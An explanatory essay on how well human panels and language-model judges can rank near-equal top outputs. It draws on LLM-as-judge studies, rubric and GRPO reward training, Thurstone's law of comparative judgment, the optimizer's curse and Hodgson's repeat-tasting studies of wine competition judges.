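# Can human or model judges reliably rank the best outputs?

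## What it means to rank the best, and why AI training depends on it

Many decisions depend on ranking things that are all good. Wine competitions award gold medals, gymnastics panels separate finalists by fractions of a point, scientific conferences reject sound papers because they lack room, and AI developers train language models on judgments of which of two answers is better. Human and AI judges can usually tell good work from bad, but that doesn't show how well they can rank several excellent candidates.

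*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI work, uses the example of a profit-and-loss report for a music tour. The assignment comes from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks that OpenAI released in 2025. An accountant has written one report and an AI system another. Suppose both add up correctly and a client would be happy with either. Another accountant, who does not know who wrote which, must say which is better.

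In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to make choices of this kind. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. When two professionals graded the same piece of work, they agreed 71% of the time. This measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and random guessing would score at least 50%. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest AI systems, because graders could more easily tell those systems' work from an expert's.

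### Rejecting, grading and ordering

Judging covers at least three tasks. Rejecting means keeping out work below some standard. Grading means sorting work into broad bands, such as gold, silver and bronze. Ordering means saying which of the best few is the best. Ordering is hard because the quality gap, the true difference in quality between two items, is small. An examiner whose marks vary by about three points will almost never pass an essay worth 40 when the pass mark is 60. The same examiner will sometimes put a borderline essay in the wrong band, and will do little better than chance at ordering two essays worth 91 and 92.

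Average figures for a judge's accuracy mix these tasks together. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that made model judges popular, used six models' answers to a set of 80 questions called MT-Bench. It compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. But GPT-4's agreement with the people ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart, so a benchmark with more mismatched pairs would have produced a higher average from the same judge. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a similar pattern for the newer GPT-5, from 66% accuracy on small gaps to 94% on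 large ones.

### Consistency, consensus and validity

Consistency, consensus and validity are easy to confuse. Consistency is how closely one judge's repeated verdicts on the same item match. Consensus is how closely different judges agree on an item. Validity is how closely verdicts match true quality, or some outside measure of it.

In the invented table below, three judges each score six answers out of 100, then score them again some weeks later. The table also lists each answer's true quality, which no real judge can see.

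| Answer | True quality | Judge 1 (two readings) | Judge 2 (two readings) | Judge 3 (two readings) | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 90, 90 | 89, 90 | 91, 90 | 90 |
| B | 94 | 91, 92 | 92, 92 | 92, 93 | 92 |
| C | 92 | 94, 94 | 93, 94 | 94, 95 | 94 |
| D | 90 | 96, 96 | 96, 95 | 97, 96 | 96 |
| E | 60 | 61, 60 | 59, 60 | 60, 60 | 60 |
| F | 40 | 40, 41 | 39, 40 | 40, 40 | 40 |

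Each judge's two scores for an answer differ by at most one point, so consistency is high. Different judges' scores for the same answer differ by at most two points, so consensus is high as well. The panel works as a filter, since it puts E and F at the bottom, but it fails to find the best answer, ranking D first and A fourth. This could happen if the answers get longer from A to D and all three judges mistake length for thoroughness. That would be a shared error, a mistake that all the judges tend to make about the same item. Averaging the scores cannot remove it, and adding a fourth judge with the same taste would make the panel look more trustworthy without correcting the error.

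Real model judges show versions of this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them over about 541,000 judgments. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favored one position in about 69% of verdicts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in about 63%. Both repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95. Some of that consistency came from running the models at a setting that suppresses most random variation. Still, a test that checked only repeatability would have passed both judges.

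A judge can also give steady verdicts because it misses changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model judges on scientific claims before and after the claims were edited. Some edits were harmless changes to style or format. Others made the claim overreach its evidence, for instance by removing a hedge, and human annotators confirmed that these edits changed the correct verdict. At settings where every judge ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits, the verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The edits were small by design, which makes the result relevant to close comparisons.

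True quality is seldom known outside an invented table. Researchers substitute something they can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, how often later papers cite a paper, or what a group of experts decided. Each substitute has its own errors. *Joules-to-GDP*, for example, used human experts as the outside measure for a model judge, which agreed with them on 23 of 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 84%. Pairs of model judges in the same study agreed with each other 72 to 77% of the time, but agreement between models can't replace an outside measure of quality.

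### Measures of agreement and error

Research on judges often uses a few statistics. Standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their average. When one judge scores the same item many times, the standard deviation of those scores measures the judging noise, the random part of the judge's error. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation, meaning it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the truly better item, and random guessing would score 50%.

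These measures can give very different results for the same judges. Across all six answers in the table, the panel's averages correlate almost perfectly with true quality, at 0.985. But the panel orders only nine of the fifteen pairs correctly, for a pairwise accuracy of 60% and a tau of 0.2. All nine include E or F. Among the four good answers, pairwise accuracy is zero and tau is −1.

The high correlation comes from the two bad answers, and the same thing can happen with published figures. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, mark short science answers against checklists. Zhu then computed a common reliability coefficient from the 180 answers with usable verdicts and got 0.52. A marker that made no mistakes would also have got 0.52, because the coefficient mostly reflected the set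 of answers. In simulations that held the judge's error rate just under 5%, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Readers can therefore learn little about a judge from a reliability figure unless they also know how widely the items varied.

Raw agreement needs a correction as well, since two judges will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and rescales the rest, so that 0 means no better than luck and 1 means complete agreement. The judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched the human verdict on 79 to 85% of the MT-Bench pairs where people had a preference, but their kappas ran only from 0.38 to 0.51. (Part of that drop probably reflects ties, which the raw figure leaves out.)

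### Scores and comparisons

Judges can score one item at a time (pointwise scoring) or see two items together and choose the better one (pairwise comparison). Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off. Pointwise scoring needs only one judgment per item, but it may miss subtle differences. Pairwise comparison puts those differences side by side, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten answers to 4,950 for a hundred.

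In practice, both formats can produce verdicts that carry little information. *QUEST* (2026), which presents a system that writes research reports, first used a model judge to score each report against a rubric, a written list of criteria. About half the scores were at or near the maximum, so they did little to separate the good reports from the rest. *QUEST* then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger model, and the stronger model's report won nearly every time. After both attempts, the developers had to design a different comparison.

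Forcing a judge to choose can also produce a preference where there is little or no difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers asked two small OpenAI models to score pairs of answers on a ten-point scale. The average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither model scored one set of answers significantly higher than the other. The same models still picked winners when asked to, but on many questions with almost no gap in score, they changed their pick when asked again. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues added irrelevant features that appeal to model judges and found that pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. By contrast, Landesberg found that pairwise comparison recovered real differences that GPT-5's tied scores had hidden. The better format seems to depend on whether ties or distractions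 are the bigger problem.

### How AI developers use rankings

A language model first learns by predicting text. Developers then train it by having it produce answers, rewarding the better ones, and adjusting the model so that similar answers become more likely. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three sources of the reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer against a known solution. For open-ended work, such as essays or medical advice, developers rely on human feedback or a model judge that applies a rubric.

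With human feedback, people typically compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores new answers. The people supply the rankings once, and the reward model then extends them to far more answers than anyone could read. With a rubric, the judge checks each criterion separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the usual formula:

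r = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each w is the weight of a criterion, and v is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. A rubric for a medical question might give a weight of 5 to the correct diagnosis, 4 to recognizing an emergency and 1 to mentioning the usual treatment. An answer that omits only the treatment scores 0.9. Two answers that meet every criterion both score 1.0, even if a doctor would much prefer one of them.

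Developers also use judges without any further training. In best-of-n selection, a model produces n answers to a question and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. Landesberg gives an example with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the 0.90, but if a judge gives all four the same top mark, the choice is left to chance and the expected quality falls to about 0.74. That judge may be correct that all four answers are good, but the tie still loses nearly all the benefit of producing four.

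Training on a model judge's verdicts works, at least from a low enough starting point. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that trains on pairwise rewards with no human preference data. People preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge could recognize better writing than the original model produced, but weaker evidence that it could rank the best pieces, because the comparison was with the model before training.

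### Why the top of the range matters more as models improve

As a model improves, it produces fewer bad answers, so a judge's ability to reject them matters less. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and the method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 average 0.75, so the method pushes the model toward the first two answers and away from the others. If all four score 0.9, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) identifies this as the reason a fixed rubric loses its value during training. The model's answers come to satisfy the rubric, so the scores stop separating them. In that study, about three-quarters of groups contained only answers scoring 0.8 or higher.

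Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They find that a reward model does the most damage when it cannot distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones, and that its errors about poor answers matter much less, because training steers a model toward the answers the reward model scores highest.

An AI developer or a competition organizer needs to know how large a quality gap must be before a judge can detect it. One way to measure this would be to find the gap at which the judge picks the better item 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With model judges, researchers can estimate this directly by building pairs with known differences. Most human panels don't have known differences to check against, so the estimate has to start from how much judges disagree with themselves and with one another.

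## Why statistics makes close rankings hard

The smallest quality gap a judge can detect depends on how noisy the judge's decisions are. A formula from 1927 relates the two, and much of what competition organizers and AI developers can learn from statistics about close rankings follows from it.

### A model of a noisy comparison

Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that people who compare the same two things repeatedly do not always give the same answer. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure qualities for which no instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He supposed that a judge's impression of a drawing's quality varies slightly from one look to the next, following a normal distribution, or bell curve, around a typical value. When comparing two drawings, the judge picks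 whichever makes the better impression at that moment.

Suppose the quality gap is g and the judging noise is s. The difference between the two impressions then averages g. Its standard deviation is √2·s rather than s, because two separate errors go into it. The judge chooses correctly whenever the difference has the right sign, which gives

P(correct) = Φ( g / (√2·s) )

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With no gap, the formula gives 50%. A gap half as large as the noise gives 64%, a gap equal to the noise 76%, and a gap twice as large 92%. A judge reaches 75% accuracy at a gap of 0.95s, so the smallest difference that a judge will usually detect is about the size of the judging noise. Reaching 95% takes a gap of 2.33s.

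This is the simplest of Thurstone's five cases. The full law allows the errors on the two items to be correlated. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both drawings, and that error mostly cancels when the two are compared. An unusually fine drawing can also make the one beside it seem worse, which pushes the errors in opposite directions. Thurstone expected both effects to be small for complicated things like handwriting, and he set the correlation to zero.

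Thurstone's scale measures how good things seem to the judge. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, a companion paper, he pointed out that the proportions in the law measure how often judgments agree, with no outside standard of correctness. The formula gives the chance of a *correct* answer only if the judge's typical impression matches true quality. Thurstone also extended the law from one person judging many times to many people judging once each. In that case, s includes differences in taste as well as momentary error. He thought this extension was safe as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features.

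The Bradley-Terry model is closely related to Thurstone's. Each item gets a positive strength p, and the chance that item i beats item j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, decades after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it. The two models usually make similar predictions. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, and Thurstone's formula predicts 91%. Both models can also be used to estimate the gaps between items from the share of comparisons each item wins. Chess ratings are based on this idea, and so is the standard way of training a reward model from people's choices between answers.

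### One hundred items and one judge

Imagine a competition with 100 entries whose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One judge scores them all, with random error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. This judge is fairly good. The scores would correlate with true quality at 0.89, and the judge would order two randomly chosen entries correctly about 85% of the time.

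The best two entries are harder to rank. The statistician Karl Pearson, in *Life of Francis Galton*, gave the average gap between the first and second of 100 normally distributed items as 0.36 standard deviations. For that gap, the formula gives a success rate of Φ(0.36 / 0.707), or just under 70%. The gap varies widely between competitions, and in half of them it is smaller than about 0.26. Very small gaps lower accuracy more than large gaps raise it, so the judge's average success rate on the top pair is slightly lower, at about 67%.

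Organizers usually select from a whole field rather than compare just two entries. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, showed that under this kind of model the expected error rate depends only on the reliability of the scores and the fraction of entries selected. By their method, if the organizer in the example keeps the 50 entries with the highest scores, about 85% of them belong in the true top 50. If ten win medals, about 68% of the medalists belong in the true top ten. If there is a single first prize, the best entry wins a little under half the time. The judge is equally good in all three cases, but the task shifts from rejecting weak entries toward ordering strong ones.

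Bartoš and Martinková describe their error rates as a lower bound, because the calculation assumes that random noise is the judge's only fault.

### Range restriction

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Statisticians measure the variation as variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality has variance σ² and the noise has variance s², then

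reliability = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Over all 100 entries, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.80. The truly best tenth are the entries whose quality is more than about 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The variance of quality among them is only about 0.17, compared with 1 for all entries. The judge's noise is the same, so the reliability falls to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.25), or about 0.40. Accuracy on a random pair from this group is about 70%, down from 85% for all entries.

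Someone who saw only the final round could easily conclude that the organizer had hired a worse judge for it. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, make this point about grant proposals. A finding that reviewers did not agree about applications that had already won funding led others to call peer review arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues add that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual estimate of reliability can be exactly zero even when the true value is higher.

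The way researchers pick the top group can lower measured reliability further. Suppose two judges with a noise of 0.5 score all 100 entries, and a researcher keeps the ten with the highest average scores. If the researcher uses those same scores to calculate the reliability of a single judge, the result is only about 0.21. A new judge with the same noise would have a reliability of about 0.51 on the same ten entries. The results differ because selecting entries by their average scores narrows the spread of those averages but leaves the two judges' disagreement about each entry as wide as before. A study that uses one set of scores both to choose its finalists and to measure its judges will therefore make the judges appear less reliable than they are.

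More judges can offset range restriction. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of m judges' scores as mR / (1 + (m − 1)R), where R is the reliability of one judge. Among the truly best tenth, a panel needs six judges to reach the reliability of 0.80 that a single judge had over the whole field.

### What a panel can and cannot fix

In the best-known success of averaging, the Victorian scientist Francis Galton collected a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.8%, as Galton's biographer Pearson reports. Individual guesses were much further off, but overestimates and underestimates largely canceled.

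If judges' errors are independent, averaging the scores of m judges divides the judging noise by √m. For a top pair with a gap of 0.36, three judges rank the pair correctly about 81% of the time, and five do so about 87% of the time. Reaching 95% takes eleven judges, which is a large panel, though some competitions could use one that size.

But eleven judges reach 95% accuracy only for a gap of exactly 0.36. Across many competitions, where the gap between the top two entries varies, the same panel would order them correctly about 84% of the time. Raising that average to 95% would take roughly 170 judges, because the top two entries are sometimes almost identical. An organizer who can accept a tie in those cases would need far fewer judges.

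Shared error sets a firmer limit. Suppose the judges' errors on an item correlate at 0.3, perhaps because they trained together or all like a confident style. Each judge's error variance of 0.25 then has a shared part of 0.075 and a private part of 0.175. Averaging over more judges shrinks the private part toward zero but not the shared part. Even an infinitely large panel keeps a noise of √0.075, about 0.27, on every item, which is as much as about 3.3 independent judges would have. Its accuracy on the top pair is Φ(0.36 / 0.387), or 82%, compared with 78% for five judges and 80% for eleven.

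Lowering the correlation between judges' errors helps far more than adding judges. If the organizer could find judges whose errors correlate at 0.1, the limit would rise from 82% to about 95%. This is a reason to recruit judges with different training and tastes, even if some are slightly noisier. It also suggests caution about panels of AI models, since models trained on similar data may well make similar mistakes.

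Errors that judges share can distort a ranking when they affect particular entries, such as when every judge overlooks the same flaw in one entry. If every judge is equally severe and marks every entry two points too low, the order does not change.

### Whether the top is always the hardest place to rank

If the quality of outputs follows a bell curve and the noise in judgments is constant, neighboring outputs are easier to rank near the top than in the middle. Fewer outputs lie near the top, so the gaps between them are larger.

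In 1902, Galton asked how a competition should divide its prize money between first and second place. He wanted each prize to reflect how far its winner was ahead of the best competitor who won nothing. This required the average distances between first, second and third, and he found that the first prize should be close to three times the second. Pearson thought the method explained why the marks of the top few examinees often differ so much more than marks in the middle of the list.

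The table gives the average gaps for the 100 entries in the example, and the chance of ordering each pair correctly when the gap equals its average.

| True ranks | Average gap | One judge | Eleven independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.360 | 69% | 95% |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0.202 | 61% | 83% |
| 10th and 11th | 0.055 | 53% | 60% |
| 50th and 51st | 0.025 | 51% | 55% |

Pearson estimated the gap between the 50th and 51st entries at one-tenth of the gap between the first and second, and an exact calculation makes it closer to one-fourteenth. Ordering the 50th and 51st entries with 95% accuracy would take more than 2,000 independent judges. Their order rarely matters unless the organizer has to set a cutoff between them. A cutoff between the tenth and eleventh entries often does matter, and a single judge is close to guessing which of those two is better.

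The wide gap at the top depends on the bell curve's long upper tail. Many kinds of quality have no such tail because they have a maximum, as when a proof is complete and correct or an answer meets every criterion in a rubric. Suppose the quality of the 100 entries is spread evenly up to a fixed maximum, with the same standard deviation of 1. The best two then differ by only about 0.034 on average, and the judge orders them correctly 52% of the time instead of 69%. The overall reliability is still 0.80, so it doesn't reflect this drop.

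A maximum *mark* can have a similar effect even when quality itself has no limit, because it produces ties.

Earlier selection also reduces the differences in quality between entries. Pearson remarked that the first two horses in the Derby are the best of a far larger number of potential runners. Suppose that an earlier round, judged perfectly, has already picked the best 100 entries out of 10,000. The standard deviation of quality among them is about 0.31, and the judge's reliability is 0.28. The effect is smaller for the top two, whose average gap shrinks from 0.36 to about 0.25, and the judge's accuracy in ordering them falls from 69% to 64%. So a very selective competition may still have a visible winner while the order of the other finalists is mostly luck.

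All of these figures are based on a judge whose noise is the same at every level of quality. But Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, found that judges in most of the sports they studied agreed more closely about the best performances. The top is therefore harder to rank only if the gaps in quality shrink faster than the noise does. In a competition where the best entries are far apart in quality and the judges are consistent, the winner could be easier to identify than the median entry. The best AI answer to a well-understood question is probably harder to identify than the median one, because many candidates are nearly as good as an answer can be.

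### What a wrong order costs

In the example, the best entry wins less than half the time, but the entries that beat it are usually very good. The best of 100 entries averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the entry the judge scores highest averages 2.24. The judge therefore achieves 89% of a perfect judge's gain over a random pick. The average loss, 0.27 standard deviations, is smaller than the average gap between the best and second-best entries.

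The 89% is the correlation between the scores and true quality, which equals the square root of the reliability, √0.80. Personnel psychologists worked out in the 1940s that this correlation is the share of the possible benefit that a selection method captures. Under the bell-curve model, the share is the same however many entries the organizer selects. The judge correctly identifies 85% of the top 50, 68% of the top ten, and the winner less than half the time, but captures 89% of the possible gain in average quality in each case.

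Mistakes cluster among entries that are nearly equal, so they do little harm. Bartoš and Martinková note that most errors fall close to the line between selected and rejected candidates. A plain error rate counts rejecting a candidate just above that line as heavily as rejecting an outstanding one, so they suggest weighting errors by their size.

When an AI developer wants one good answer out of many, a user loses little by getting the second-best answer if it is nearly as good as the best. But selection also helps less when the candidates are alike. Suppose that a model's answers to one question vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the judge's noise is still 0.5. The reliability is then 0.14, and best-of-n selection achieves about 37% of the improvement that a perfect judge would, which is itself small because the answers are so similar. The developer might gain more by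 generating more varied answers than by looking for a slightly better judge.

One entry may win a gold medal, a grant or a large contract while another that was just as good gets nothing. That is a great loss for the competitor, even though an organizer who only wants a good winner loses almost nothing. The calculation also covers only random noise. If judges share an error that favors weaker entries, the winner can be much worse than the best entry.

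### Why the winner's score is too high

The highest score in a noisy competition tends to be higher than the true quality of the entry that received it. An entry usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the judge's error happened to favor it. In the example, the top score averages 2.80, while the true quality of the entry that receives it averages 2.24. The judge is not biased toward any entry, so the difference of 0.56 comes entirely from picking the highest of 100 noisy scores.

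Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. They simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values and noisy estimates, and calculated the "expected disappointment", the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeded its true value. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reported that an error in the simulation had made most of these figures too small.

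The corrected figures, measured in units of the noise, show that the curse weakens as the options move apart and the best one becomes easier to identify. When the three options are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85. When neighboring options are one unit apart, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22). At three units apart, the choice is right 98% of the time and the disappointment falls to 0.07.

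The gap between the top score and the true value also grows with the number of candidates. Among equally good options, the top score exceeds the true value on average by about 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three candidates, 2.04 with 30 and 2.51 with 100. An AI developer who generates more answers per question will therefore see the best score rise even if the extra answers are no better than the first few.

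The remedy is to pull each score toward the average. According to *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, the best prediction of an item's true score is its observed score multiplied by the reliability, with both scores measured from the average. With a reliability of 0.80, the winning score of 2.80 becomes 2.24, which equals the winners' average true score in the example.

If the same judge scored every entry, this adjustment shrinks all the scores by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. The adjustment can change the winner when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one judge gives entry A a score of 2.8, while four independent judges give entry B an average of 2.5. B's average has a reliability of 0.94, so its adjusted score is 2.35, while A's is 2.24. Entry B is probably better, although A has the higher raw score.

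Few competitions make this adjustment. In *Disentangling Wine Judges' Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference*, Bodington (2017) used blind repeat tastings to show that judges' ratings of the same wine vary at random, so awards depend on a single draw from the ratings each judge might have given. Awards based on the judges' expected ratings would have gone to different wines.

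## What happens when wine judges taste the same wine twice

The examples so far assumed a level of judging noise. Wine competitions are one of the few places where researchers have measured it, because an organizer can pour the same wine several times without telling the judges. A gymnast can't repeat a routine exactly, and a reviewer who reads the same paper twice will probably recognize it.

### The California State Fair experiment

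Robert Hodgson is a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owns a small winery in northern California. He became interested in competitions after his wines won at some events and got nothing at others, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) describes a test that ran during the California State Fair's wine competition from 2005 to 2008.

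Each panel of four judges tasted a set of about 30 wines. The set included triplicates (three glasses poured from the same bottle), and the judges did not know which glasses those were. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, and they scored each wine on a scale from 80 to 100.

When a judge scored the same wine repeatedly, the scores had a typical standard deviation of 3.6 points, pooled across all the judges. The NZ Herald, a New Zealand newspaper, gives the example of a wine that a judge scores at 90, then 86 a few minutes later, and then 94. About 10% of the judges kept their repeat scores within one medal group, such as silver. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores that ranged from bronze to gold, or wider.

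Noise of 3.6 points is large on a 20-point scale, since three scores for one wine would typically span about six points. By Thurstone's formula, a judge would correctly order two wines that were really two points apart 65% of the time, and two wines four points apart 78% of the time. A panel of four judges with independent errors would order them correctly 78% and 94% of the time. Both sets of figures assume that the judges have no shared error, which repeat tastings can't detect.

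Some of the noise may come from the tasting conditions. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) notes that glasses from one bottle can taste different because of the wine that came before, a tired palate, or the time a glass has stood in the air. But judges face these conditions at any competition, so 3.6 points is a reasonable estimate of the noise that affects an entry. Hodgson blamed the workload. He told the NZ Herald that some experts taste very well when sitting alone, but that judging 100 wines is "beyond human ability".

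### Whether organizers can pick out the consistent judges

In Hodgson's results, a judge's consistency in one year did not predict their consistency in the next (the correlation was −0.01). An organizer would therefore probably not solve the problem by inviting back only the judges who repeated their scores well.

Luck can make a judge look consistent. If every judge had the same noise of 3.6 points, about one in twelve would still give a particular wine three scores within a two-point range, though fewer would do so for several wines. A standard deviation calculated from three scores is also very imprecise, so a short test could miss real differences between judges. The correlation of −0.01 therefore means that a few repeat tastings are a poor way to choose next year's panel, but it doesn't prove that all judges are equally good.

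Hodgson and Cao's *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013) proposed a test that requires a judge to give identical wines the same award, or awards within a set number of steps of each other. The test allows for the probability of passing by luck. Few judges at a major competition passed. Many of those who failed had long careers in the wine industry, so professional experience doesn't seem to guarantee consistency.

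In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) instead examined correlations between the ratings that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings were strongly and positively correlated, but those of about 10% of judges, or five or six people, looked no different from random numbers. This method needs no repeat pours, so organizers can apply it to ordinary competition results. However, it measures whether judges agree with each other rather than whether each judge is consistent, so a judge with unusual but steady tastes could fail it.

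### How much of a panel's scoring reflects the wine

Hodgson also used analysis of variance to examine why scores differed within each panel. This method separates the variation that comes from differences between the wines, from some judges being stricter than others, and from judges preferring different wines. The repeat pours show how much variation to expect from noise alone, so the method can test whether each cause has a detectable effect.

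In 30 of the 65 panels, the wine was the only factor with a detectable effect on the scores. Hodgson concluded that only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on wine quality.

This conclusion may be too harsh on some of the other 35. One strict judge lowers the scores of all wines in the flight equally, which leaves their order unchanged, although a wine could still miss a medal if the competition applies one cutoff to every panel. Differences in taste are a more serious problem for ranking because they make the result depend on who sits on the panel.

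The finding may also overstate the agreement between judges within some of the 30 panels. With few repeat pours, the analysis had little power to detect differences between judges, so it could have missed them.

### Why rejections are easier to repeat

Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. This fits the idea that rejecting bad work is easier than ranking good work. But Hodgson coded every rejected wine as 80, so two rejections of the same wine always matched, which could explain part of the pattern.

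For example, a judge might reject any wine that seems worth less than 82. Suppose a poor wine seems worth 76 on average, with a noise of 3.6 points. The judge will reject it at all three tastings about 86% of the time, and the data will then show three identical scores of 80. With the same noise, a wine that seems worth 90 on average will get scores that span about six points. The judge's impressions of the two wines vary equally, but only the better wine's scores reflect this variation. Any wine whose three scores average 80 must have received 80 each time, since the scale has no lower score.

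Judges may also find bad wine easier to recognize. Pooch Pucilowski, who ran the State Fair competition for 26 years, writes in *Observations on Wine Judging* (2019) that faults are far easier to find than good qualities, and that a slight off-smell or too much browning can be enough to condemn a wine. A judge who notices the same off-smell in all three glasses will reject all three, whatever the scale.

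Both explanations are probably partly right, and Hodgson's scores cannot show how much each contributes. It would help to repeat the tastings on a scale that continues well below the rejection line, like the one at a French competition in 2022, where average scores for white wines went as low as 71.8. This could show whether judges' scores for bad wines really vary less than their scores for good ones. Such a pattern may not hold in every field, since judges in most sports agree more closely about the best performances.

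The distinction hardly matters to an organizer who only wants to keep bad wine out, because a judge who rejects the same wine three times has done that. It matters more to whether judges perceive bad wine more precisely than good wine, which Hodgson's study does not establish.

Judges' habits add to the difficulty near the medal cutoffs. Pucilowski told the State Fair judges every year that giving a gold is the hardest thing for a judge to do. Bodington (2023) describes a study of 8,400 ratings on a scale with medal cutoffs at 80, 85 and 90, in which unusually many scores fell just below those cutoffs. Judges may have been reluctant to award the next medal up. Many of the wines were within about a point of a different result, a margin much smaller than the noise Hodgson measured.

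### Gold medals at 13 competitions

*An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) compared the results of wines entered in several competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold medalists received no award in at least one other competition. Hodgson concluded that winning a gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning one at another, and so chance greatly influenced which wines won.

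The 84% figure is high partly because the wines had many chances to miss out on an award. Hodgson told the Los Angeles Times that among wines that entered five competitions and won at least one gold, about 75% got no award from at least one of the others. A 29% chance of getting no award at each of the other four competitions would be enough to produce that 75%.

Hodgson based his claim of independence on a better test. According to a newspaper article quoted in Meyer's blog post *Fun With Statistics*, he took wines that had entered the same number of competitions, such as five, and counted how many won no golds, one gold, two golds and so on. The results were nearly identical to those from flipping a coin five times, if the coin came up heads 9% of the time.

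The table compares the counts expected from pure chance with those expected if the competitions agreed to some extent. The second case uses a simple model in which scores at different competitions follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3, and each competition gives gold to its top 9%.

| Golds won in five competitions | Pure chance | Scores correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 69% |
| One | 31% | 21% |
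| Two | 6% | 7% |
| Three or more | 0.6% | 2.9% |

If golds were awarded by chance alone, about three of 500 wines would win three or more. Even this weak agreement would raise that number to about 15. The golds in Hodgson's data closely matched what chance would produce, which is evidence against much agreement between the 13 competitions as a group.

Disagreement over gold medals doesn't prove that the judges scored at random, because golds are rare and even competitions that agree fairly well will often give them to different wines. If scores at two competitions correlated at 0.5, a wine that won gold at one would have only a 31% chance of winning gold at the other. Medal counts also leave out what the scores show about the other wines.

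### Objections from the wine world

Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's wine contest, told the Los Angeles Times that the idea that everything is chance was "hogwash". Joe Roberts, a wine blogger, objected that competitions differ widely in how they are run and how skilled their judges are, so a meaningful gold from a well-designed contest could look random once Hodgson pooled it with results from the other contests.

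The arithmetic supports Roberts. Thirteen competitions make 78 pairs. If four of the competitions agreed well with one another and the other nine gave out medals at random, only six of the 78 pairs would show more agreement than chance. The overall counts would then look much like coin flips, even though golds from those four competitions were informative. Roberts acknowledged that consumers would still have trouble using them, because nobody tells them which competitions are reliable.

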